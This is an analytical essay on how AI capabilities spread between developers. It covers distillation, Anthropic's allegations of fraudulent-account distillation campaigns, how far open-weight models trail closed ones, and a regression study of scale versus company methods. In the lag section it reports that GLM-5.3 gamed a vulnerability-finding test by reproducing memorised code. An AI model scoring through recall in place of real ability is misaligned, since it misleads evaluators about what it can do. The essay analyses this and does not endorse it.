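A competitor can adopt an advance sooner if it already has a good pre-trained model. Z.ai says in *GLM-5.3* that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. Z.ai announced it about two months after GLM-5.2 and reported a 50 percent improvement on its internal coding test. Methods that developers can add after pre-training are therefore likely to spread faster than a new network design, which requires pre-training a new model.

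Economists have long found that companies benefit from their competitors' research. In one study that Epoch AI cites, a 10 percent increase in research spending by companies working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3 percent. An effect of this size gives little reason to expect that copying ideas could make up for a tenfold gap in compute, although market value isn't a measure of AI capability.

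### How distillation works

Distillation lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities without finding out how its developer trained it. In the original version, a smaller "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might assign 95 percent to "Canberra" and 4 percent to "Sydney". The student learns both numbers, so it also learns which wrong answer is most likely.

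A competitor usually sees only the text that the teacher produces. In the broader version of distillation, the competitor collects many prompts, has the teacher answer them, removes bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest. Each answer contains less information than the full set of probabilities, but long answers that show the teacher's reasoning can still teach the student a way to work through problems.

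DeepSeek used R1 as a teacher for several models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. There were about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI gives the results on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
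| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The models in the first two rows differ more in size than they appear to, because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters in total. The largest student is therefore much smaller than R1, yet it kept most of R1's performance.

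The result depends heavily on the test. The smallest student kept 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but less than half on GPQA. GPQA questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 percent. The smallest student kept about a fifth of R1's advantage over guessing on GPQA, and the largest kept about four fifths.

Training on the examples takes little compute. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, one pass through 4 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. But Alibaba had already used thousands of times as much compute to pre-train the student model. Distillation replaced much of the compute-intensive work of teaching the model to reason, but very little of the pre-training.

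### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI finds that the students needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same score on GPQA, and orders of magnitude less on MATH. Those figures overstate the method's benefit because each covers only one test. A student can learn to solve competition problems while storing far fewer facts than its teacher, and OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge.

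Evidence on broader ability is thinner. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. GPT-5 mini may have several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, and human voters preferred the larger model only about 56 percent of the time. Savings in data, parameters and compute aren't interchangeable, so these examples don't combine into one estimate. Epoch AI tentatively judges that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it.

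Suppose distillation multiplies the smaller developer's effective compute by four and does nothing for the larger one. A compute ratio of 10 to 1 then becomes 10 to 4. With the exponent from the Chinchilla experiments, the larger developer's reducible loss would be about 13 percent lower than the smaller one's, compared with 30 percent without distillation. That would considerably help a company that wants to sell nearly the same product.

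A student model also can't learn everything by imitation. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argues that reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. The smaller developer would still have to build the tasks and software for that training and pay to run it. But Anthropic's allegations suggest that a competitor's model can help with that work too.

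### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. The last column converts the alleged exchanges into tokens, using Lambert's rough figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange.

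| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Main targets | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive queries | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | 130 billion |

Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, so that the grades could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. It also describes competitors using models like Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks for such training. Both practices would save a smaller developer some of the work that it can't replace by training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers.

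Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence". It cites internet addresses, shared payment methods and account details that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and other companies had seen the same activity on their platforms. The statement describes this evidence but doesn't include data that outsiders could check.

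Anthropic also has an interest in how people interpret the case. It supports American export controls on chips and argues that Chinese progress doesn't show the controls have failed, because that progress "in significant part" reflects capabilities taken from American models. Its own numbers support this argument more strongly for some companies than for others. DeepSeek's alleged total is 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. MiniMax's is more than thirty times DeepSeek's, and Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Anthropic's statement doesn't estimate how much any of the three companies' models improved.

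Some evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that developers train on one another's outputs. Analysts infer which models are related by comparing the words and phrases that each uses unusually often. In one such analysis, DeepSeek seemed to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this method, and it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

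Fortune (2026) noted that the dispute is partly about what counts as ordinary practice. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", because developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. It objects to distilling a competitor's model against that competitor's rules.

When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. If this is true, a competitor can start collecting a new model's outputs almost at once, and most of the remaining delay comes from training.

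### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the delay count the months between the release of the best open-weight model and the release of the closed model it matches. Since the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, this is also a rough measure of how far Chinese developers trail American ones.

Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index and adds more specialised tests in *Open-weight models*. Two government bodies run their own tests: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports another estimate from Lyptus Research, a safety research firm.

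| Source | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Cyber, software, science, reasoning, mathematics | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
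| The Decoder, 2026 | Length of cyber tasks | Open models generally | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly, from photos | Open models generally | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These lags are much shorter than the year or more that an open model took to match GPT-4, but they don't show a steady decline since then. Epoch AI's general figure was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and has since risen to four. On cyber tasks, AISI found that the lag had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months seen for most of 2025. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

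Epoch AI's estimate of the lag also depends on what counts as catching up. For each day, its researchers take the best open-weight model and find the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. They repeatedly resample the test results to allow for error, and count the open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. If they instead require the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grows from four months to six.

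The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. By that comparison, the four-month figure understates the lag.

AISI's results show that the lag can be longer for sustained work. Its short tasks test particular skills, while its long ones require a model to carry an attack through a simulated network. One long task has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. On the 32-step attack, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the long-task result as weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests, and it can't tell whether the model lacked a particular skill or lost track of what it was doing.

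A single test can make a follower look closer than it is. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on a test of exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months earlier, succeeded in 56. Epoch AI's larger estimate of GLM-5.3's lag comes from an index for which it gathered about fifteen cyber tests. Followers also differ. On the same test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models when the British and American institutes evaluated it, according to The Decoder.

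### Why the real gap may be larger

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 is the clearest sign that published lags can be too short. The model looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but on CAISI's tests it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek itself put V4 three to six months behind the frontier in its technical paper, a longer lag than its chosen tests suggested.

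CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and two of them use questions that aren't public. They produced much larger differences than the familiar public tests:

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
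| PortBench (programming) | Not public | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly not public | 46% | 63% | 79% |

One explanation is that developers of open models train more heavily for public tests, which Epoch AI considers plausible. Another is that the public tests have become too easy to separate the models. Both are probably partly right, and either one would mean that public scores understate the difference on new and difficult work.

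Models can also score well by remembering answers. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had put into open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Such a score is weaker evidence that the model can find flaws in unfamiliar code. But Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so this finding alone doesn't show that the gap between open and closed models is larger.

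A lag in months also doesn't measure how much models' abilities change in that time. Lyptus found that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag it found for open models is also 5.7 months, so open models can complete tasks about half as long. If progress sped up and the lag stayed the same, the difference in task length would grow.

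All these lags also cover only closed models that open models have already matched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026 and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60 by then, and nobody could yet say how long an open model would take to reach that score. Similarly, AISI measured its lag against models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. It warns that the result doesn't predict how quickly open models will repeat those jumps.

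On the other hand, AISI didn't tune its setup for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The open models also cost less to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so someone with a fixed budget could make more attempts with the open models.

A follower can also become far more useful while staying the same number of months behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. A customer who needs only those tasks may not care that a better model exists.

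### What slows the spread

Leading developers can hide their methods, but selling access to a model reveals what it can do. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Both companies would probably have used the original reasoning if it had been easy to get, so hiding it probably makes distillation harder.

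Blocking suspicious customers is difficult. A single prompt from a distillation campaign may look like any other request, and only the repetition across hundreds of accounts reveals the campaign. The companies that resell access to Claude mix distillation requests with those of ordinary customers, and one network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic closes an account, a new one replaces it. Anthropic has tightened its checks on new accounts, shares information with other developers, and is working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers.

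Security matters even more for a model's parameters, because a thief who copied them would immediately have the finished model, as with an open release, and wouldn't need to distil it.

Developers also restrict who can use their strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that such limits matter less once freely available models have similar abilities. The limits can still delay a competitor that wants to distil the newest model, because distilling an older open model gives worse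 results.

The most effective restriction is not to release a model at all. Rivals then cannot distill it without a theft or a leak, and the published lags do not include it. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but released it only in April 2025. A competitor that matched o3 four months after its release would have a measured lag of four months, but it would be eight months behind the announcement.

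A developer that keeps a model in-house gives up the revenue from selling it, which matters if it depends on revenue to buy more compute. It can still use the model for its own research. The builders of RoseTTAFold knew that their problem had a solution and roughly what it looked like. Competitors won't have that advantage if the developer also doesn't announce its result.

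## How much of the difference between developers is scale

A follower may be seven months behind because it has fewer chips, worse methods, or both. To separate the two causes, researchers need many models from many developers and an estimate of the compute used to train each one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson of MIT, uses this approach to compare 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

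### Splitting a score into four parts

The researchers measured each model by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, with an adjustment that sets pure guessing at zero. They estimated training compute as six operations per parameter per token of training text. Then they fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

- y is the model's score as a fraction, so the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.
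- β₀ is a constant.
- C is training compute, and β measures how much it helps. This is the part due to scale.
- δ is the same for all models from the same period. It stands for progress that the whole field shares.
- ν is the same for all models from the same developer. This is the "secret sauce".
- ε is whatever remains, and is different for each model.

Mertens and colleagues' company part, ν, includes good data, skilled engineering and access to stronger models to learn from, as well as secret algorithms.

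The estimated β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. A score of 50 percent rises to 69 percent with ten times as much compute and to 59 percent with three times as much.

The same number converts the other parts into compute. Multiplying a developer's compute by M adds β · log₁₀ M to the right-hand side, so a company effect of ν is worth a factor of

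M = 10^(ν / β)

DeepSeek's effect is 0.282, measured against a group of small developers. A typical small developer would therefore need about 2.3 times DeepSeek's compute to get the same score (10^(0.282 / 0.789) ≈ 2.3).

The coefficient for shared progress is 0.692, which gives a factor of 7.5 between the first period (ending in September 2023) and the last (beginning in July 2024). Measured between the midpoints of those periods, that is about 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold rate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for pre-training. But the coefficient for the middle period is 0.702, so on these figures the field made all of its shared progress by then and none afterwards. The standard errors are large enough that there could have been a real gain after the middle period, so the 7.5 is more believable as a total than as evidence of steady improvement.

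### Differences between and within companies

The table converts the company effects for eight developers. The intervals are rough and slightly too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in β.

| Developer | Company effect | Standard error | Compute factor | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 | 1–23 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 | 2–19 |
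| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 | 0.2–380 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 | 37–99 |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 | 41–92 |

Microsoft and Nvidia clearly got much more out of their compute than small developers did, so the 61-fold spread between companies is at least partly real. But the data can't establish that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the three companies most relevant to a question about the frontier, were more efficient than a small developer.

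The two companies at the bottom of the table also show what "secret sauce" can include. Nvidia made its Minitron 4B model by cutting down a larger model and retraining it, and the compute figure covers only the retraining. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text that larger models had written. Both are good ways to build a small model, but they require access to a large one, so they don't eliminate the need for the compute used to train it.

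Models from the same company differ almost as much. Among the ten main developers' models, one at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, after accounting for compute, period and developer. Some of this difference comes from specialisation, since a company may tune one model for chat and another for exams. The rest suggests that developers can't predict very well how a training run will turn out.

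That matters for competition because it gives a smaller developer some chance of a lucky or unusually well-made model. If two companies are equally efficient on average, one has ten times as much compute, and the 41-fold spread follows a bell curve, a model from the smaller company would beat one from the larger about 13 percent of the time. If the larger company had only three times as much compute, the figure would be about 30 percent. The true chances are probably lower, because part of the spread comes from errors in the compute estimates rather than real differences between models.

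A company effect is also an average over two and a half years, so it doesn't show that any one method stayed secret for that long. A company whose methods reached its rivals within a few months would still have a large effect if it kept finding new ones. Fogelson and colleagues also raise the possibility that some improvements suit only a company's own combination of models, hardware and software. A rival could know about such an improvement and gain little from it.

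### Two shares that answer different questions

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores, the company another 14 percent and shared progress about 7 percent. The remaining 47 percent is specific to each model. Mertens and colleagues calculated these shares by adding compute, period and company to the equation in every possible order and averaging how much each one improved the fit. Among the ten main developers alone, compute explains 45 percent.

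The figures are much higher for the best model of each period. In the equation, compute accounts for 77 percent of the score of Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 model and the best of the first period, and 88 percent of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last period. The researchers conclude from this that scale drives progress at the frontier, and that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals.

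The 32 percent figure concerns differences among hundreds of models, most of them far from the frontier, while the 77 and 88 percent figures describe the make-up of two scores. Together they don't show that scale used to explain a third of the difference between developers and now explains nearly all of it.

Both kinds of share also depend on choices that have little to do with competition, such as which models are in the sample. A factor explains more variation when it varies more, and in this sample the models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. Among five developers whose compute differs by less than threefold, compute would explain very little, even if an extra chip were worth just as much to each of them.

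The shares for the two best models depend on where the compute count starts. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ operations. If it starts at 10²¹, the shares become 62 and 84 percent.

The change between the two models avoids that problem, because the starting point cancels out. GPT-4.5's score was 84.6 percent and Llama 2's was 30.2 percent, a difference of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues divide it as follows:

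- Scale: +2.9
- Shared progress: +0.7
- Company: +0.3
- Model-specific: −1.3

More compute alone could thus have produced the whole improvement. The last item means that GPT-4.5 was far less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's. The difference is equivalent to a factor of about 44 in compute.

### The compute estimates behind the result

A factor of 44 is a reason to check the compute figure for GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published it, so the researchers used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which works out to 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10²⁷, operations. Denain and Wu's middle assumption for the model was 65,000 H100s running for 120 days. At 40 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak speed, that gives about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, a fifteenth as many. Even their highest assumption, 100,000 chips for 165 days, would give only 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations if every chip ran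 at that peak speed throughout.

With the lower figure and the same β, scale's contribution falls from 2.9 points to 2.0. That is still most of the 2.5 points but no longer all of them, and most of GPT-4.5's strange inefficiency disappears.

Because these estimates were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depended on them. The best model of the last period is then DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2 percent, and they report that scale is still the main cause of progress. But they overstate V3's training compute in this check. They put it at 10^25.8 operations, which is what their formula gives for all 671 billion of V3's parameters and its 14.8 trillion training tokens. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, and counting only those gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 18 times fewer.

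By that count, V3 took only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. At the study's value of β, the extra compute accounts for 0.5 of the 1.8 log-odds points between the two scores, or a little over a quarter. The rest would have to come from better methods and data, possibly including distillation. The same correction would raise DeepSeek's estimated efficiency considerably above the factor of 2.3 in the table.

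These corrections keep β fixed, but β would also change if the researchers corrected the compute of every mixture-of-experts model in the sample, so only a new regression could determine the size of the effect. Still, the conclusion that frontier progress is nearly all scale depends heavily on one closed model whose compute estimate is probably about ten times too high. The check that excludes this model depends on another figure with the same kind of error.

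The study's own results for large models raise a further problem. When the researchers split the main developers' models into two halves by compute, β is 1.096 for the smaller models and 0.467 for the larger ones. Ten times the compute therefore triples the odds of a correct answer in the lower half but multiplies them by only 1.6 in the upper half. The compute factors are calculated by dividing by β, so better methods look more valuable among large models, where the shared gain is about 51-fold instead of 7.5-fold. These numbers are rough, with 61 models in each half, but they hardly suggest that methods stop mattering near the frontier.

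Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of the same underlying model, so they are not all separate experiments. Results also vary with the test. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the share of the best model's score due to compute fell from 75 to 73 percent. The shared gain was 11-fold, and the spread within companies was 186-fold, probably because some developers had trained specifically for mathematics.

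The researchers left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. When these models are included, training compute accounts for somewhat less of the progress at the frontier, though it remains the main factor. Every leading developer has since moved to reasoning models, so the study describes an earlier generation of models.

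Finally, the shares are not causal effects, so the 32 percent is not an estimate of how much the differences would shrink if all developers had the same number of chips. A company with good methods attracts investors and customers and buys more chips with their money, so some of the effect of its methods is counted as an effect of compute. Conversely, part of a company effect may come from experiments that only a large budget allows.

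The rough size of β is the most reliable result. Three times the compute adds about nine percentage points for a model in the middle of the scale, and better methods or a good training run can easily outweigh that. An advantage of ten or a hundred times is much harder to overcome. The history of individual companies since March 2025 gives some idea whether that still holds for reasoning models.

### The leaders in 2026

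Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into an index scored out of 100. The table lists October and November 2026 scores on version 5 of the index beside Epoch AI's estimates of compute at the end of 2025. The November scores come from *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* (2026), a Russian news report on Anthropic's newest models.

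| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Model | Score, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | GPT-6 Astra | 57 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| Meta | 996,000 | Best in October | 50 or less |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Best in October | 50 or less |
| Moonshot | No comparable estimate | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
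| DeepSeek | No comparable estimate | V4.1 Flash | 32 |

The limit of 50 for Meta and SpaceXAI is inferred from the October ranking, in which Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. No other developer's model in that ranking can have scored higher than 50.

The three developers with the most compute took the top three places, but in reverse order. This is only mild evidence that compute matters, because with five companies there would be a one in ten chance of the same top three even if compute made no difference. The result fits the idea that a developer needs a very large amount of compute to lead, and that other factors decide the order among those that have it.

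The compute estimates in this comparison are a year older than the scores, and developers kept buying chips in between. An earlier version of the index, published in January 2026, is much closer in date to the estimates. The Decoder reports its scores as 50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 49 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI therefore led Anthropic by one point when it had nearly 50% more compute.

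### Anthropic

Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, yet its Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, led the index with 58 points until Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. Google said Carbon scored 59, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Anthropic retook the lead twelve days later with Fable 5.2. These results may suggest that methods matter more than scale, but they do not prove it.

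But the disadvantage was small. At the study's value of β, a developer in the middle of the scale loses only about three percentage points by having two thirds of a rival's compute. The difference in research compute was smaller still. Anthropic spent about 60 percent of its 2025 compute budget on research and OpenAI about half, so if they divided their chips in the same proportions, Anthropic had more than 80 percent as much research compute as OpenAI. During 2026 Anthropic rented all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, and it may have had as much compute as OpenAI by the time it took the lead.

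The lead also depends on how much compute the models use to answer, which users can adjust. Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5.5 at 35 points on the lowest setting and 58 on the highest, which cost ten times as much. That difference is larger than any between the three leading developers. After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, Fable 5.2 still led at its highest setting. One setting lower, the leaders were tied at 62, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

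Anthropic's history therefore shows that a developer can lead with somewhat less compute than its largest rival. We can infer little from it about a developer with a tenth of that rival's compute, because Anthropic was never that far behind in compute during this period.

### SpaceXAI and Meta

SpaceXAI is the better test of whether chips are enough. In March 2026, under its old name, xAI, it was close to the top of LM Arena (now Arena), which ranks models by user votes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists it at 1,495 points, compared with 1,503 for Anthropic and 1,481 for OpenAI. By the last week of November, no SpaceXAI model was in the top ten of the overall ranking, as reproduced in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) by the Chinese news site IT之家.

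Scale explains part of this. SpaceXAI had about a third of OpenAI's compute and half of Anthropic's, so it should be somewhat behind both. But scale can't explain why it also scored below much smaller companies. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the Artificial Analysis rankings from June, gives Grok 4.3 a score of 53.2 on an older version of the index, compared with 54.7 for MiniMax's M3 and 53.8 for a model from Xiaomi. At $2 per chip-hour, SpaceXAI's compute at the end of 2025 would cost about $10.8 billion a year to rent, about 45 times the roughly $240 million MiniMax spent on compute in 2025.

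These scores are close enough to count as a tie, but a company with 45 times the compute shouldn't be tied. Several explanations are possible:

- SpaceXAI may have used much of its compute for serving users, for making images and video, or for larger models that weren't finished.
- Its data centres may have spent a lot of time idle or running badly, which Epoch AI's peak-speed estimates wouldn't show.
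- MiniMax may have done better on this index than on less familiar work, and Anthropic accuses it of distilling Claude on a large scale.
- SpaceXAI's methods, data or research decisions may simply have been worse.

SpaceXAI's decision to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic suggests that it was not short of chips. The data centre had about half as much computing power as SpaceXAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, and a company whose progress depended mainly on having more compute would have been reluctant to rent it to a competitor. However, the rent, about $3.1 billion a month for the full contract, was also a good reason to make the deal.

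The gap was still there in November. In Arena's ranking for web development, Grok 4.7 had 1,639 points, compared with 1,659 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 1,822 for the leader, Fable 5.2. On the usual scale, Fable 5.2 would win about 74 percent of its comparisons with Grok. IT之家 warns that Arena's votes measure what people like rather than ability, so they are weaker evidence than the index.

Meta is a less clear case because it had about five sixths of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, and may have had as much given the uncertainty in the estimates. Epoch AI infers most developers' compute from spending and power capacity, and considers its figures for Meta and Google DeepMind especially uncertain.

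Meta's Muse Wonder Full did not lead the index as a whole, but in October 2026 it had the best result of any model on one of the index's nine tests, a set of questions about long professional documents. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which covers office tasks that end in a finished file, it scored 1,857 against 1,866 for Opus 5.5, a difference well within the margin of error. In November it was fourth in Arena's overall ranking.

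Meta may have wasted its advantage until it hired better researchers in 2025. The regression slightly supports this, since Meta's company effect is the second lowest in the table. Another possible explanation is that compute takes time to turn into models. A developer has to build the data centre, run the experiments and train the model, and a company that reorganised its research in 2025 may only have begun to benefit in 2026. If the problem was delay, Meta should keep closing the gap as long as it spends as much as its rivals.

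### DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Mistral

How far behind smaller developers are depends heavily on the test. On the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader. On version 5, the gap is 12 points, measured to Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot hadn't yet released. Among models that people could download, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored highest, at 32 points each. That is 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5.

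These models' scores fell because Artificial Analysis changed its index, not because the models got worse. It replaced several tests, and questions or answers that developers can't see now make up 60 percent of the index. It also dropped the office tasks on which Kimi K3.1 Pro and Muse Wonder Full had tied with the leader. The best models are further from a perfect score on the new tests, which include long scientific tasks, where the differences between models are largest. V4.1 Flash completed 13 percent of these tasks, compared with 63 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On a private programming test, V4.1 Flash scored 28 percent and Opus 5.5 scored 46 percent.

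Scale could explain this, since small differences in reliability add up over a long task, but so could heavier training for public tests. V4.1 Flash may also be weak evidence of what DeepSeek can do with its full budget. It costs 15 cents per million input tokens, compared with eight dollars for Fable 5.2, so DeepSeek may have chosen to make a model that many people can afford instead of the best one it could build.

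A smaller developer can still lead on particular kinds of work. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67 percent on one of the two programming tests in the index, the highest of any model, and was only four points behind Gemini 4 Argon overall.

Xiaomi is known mainly for phones and household electronics and doesn't have a long record in language models. Its MiMo-V2.5-Pro was level with Grok 4.3 in June, and in November its MiMo V2.6 Flash was two points behind Grok 4.7 in Arena's web development ranking. It evidently reached that level using methods that others had published. This is good evidence that newcomers can easily adopt known architectures, but not that they can catch the leader, since Xiaomi was 7.6 points behind on the June index. Xiaomi also has a large business to pay for its research, and may have more compute than the comparison with DeepSeek suggests.

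Mistral could use the same published methods, and its founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, but no Mistral model is in the top fourteen of MEO Advisors' June list. Mistral's record shows that DeepSeek isn't a typical small developer.

It is unknown how much of Mistral's lag behind the leading developers is due to compute. Epoch AI's explorer so far covers only the five large American developers, so there is no comparable estimate for Mistral, Xiaomi, Moonshot or DeepSeek. Without one, a small company's low score could reflect too few chips or poor use of them, and a high score could come from better methods or from more chips than outsiders think the company has.

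## When a lead would be decisive

The leads in the 2026 rankings are only a few points and rarely last more than a few months. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom asks whether one project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage and dominate the world.

The lead needed to dominate the world depends on what everyone else has. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Even the power to destroy other countries may not be enough, because the holder may also need to be safe from their attacks.

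### Head starts and the speed of progress

Bostrom compares the leading project's head start with the time an AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this transition takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before the next one begins. If it takes years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will get far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

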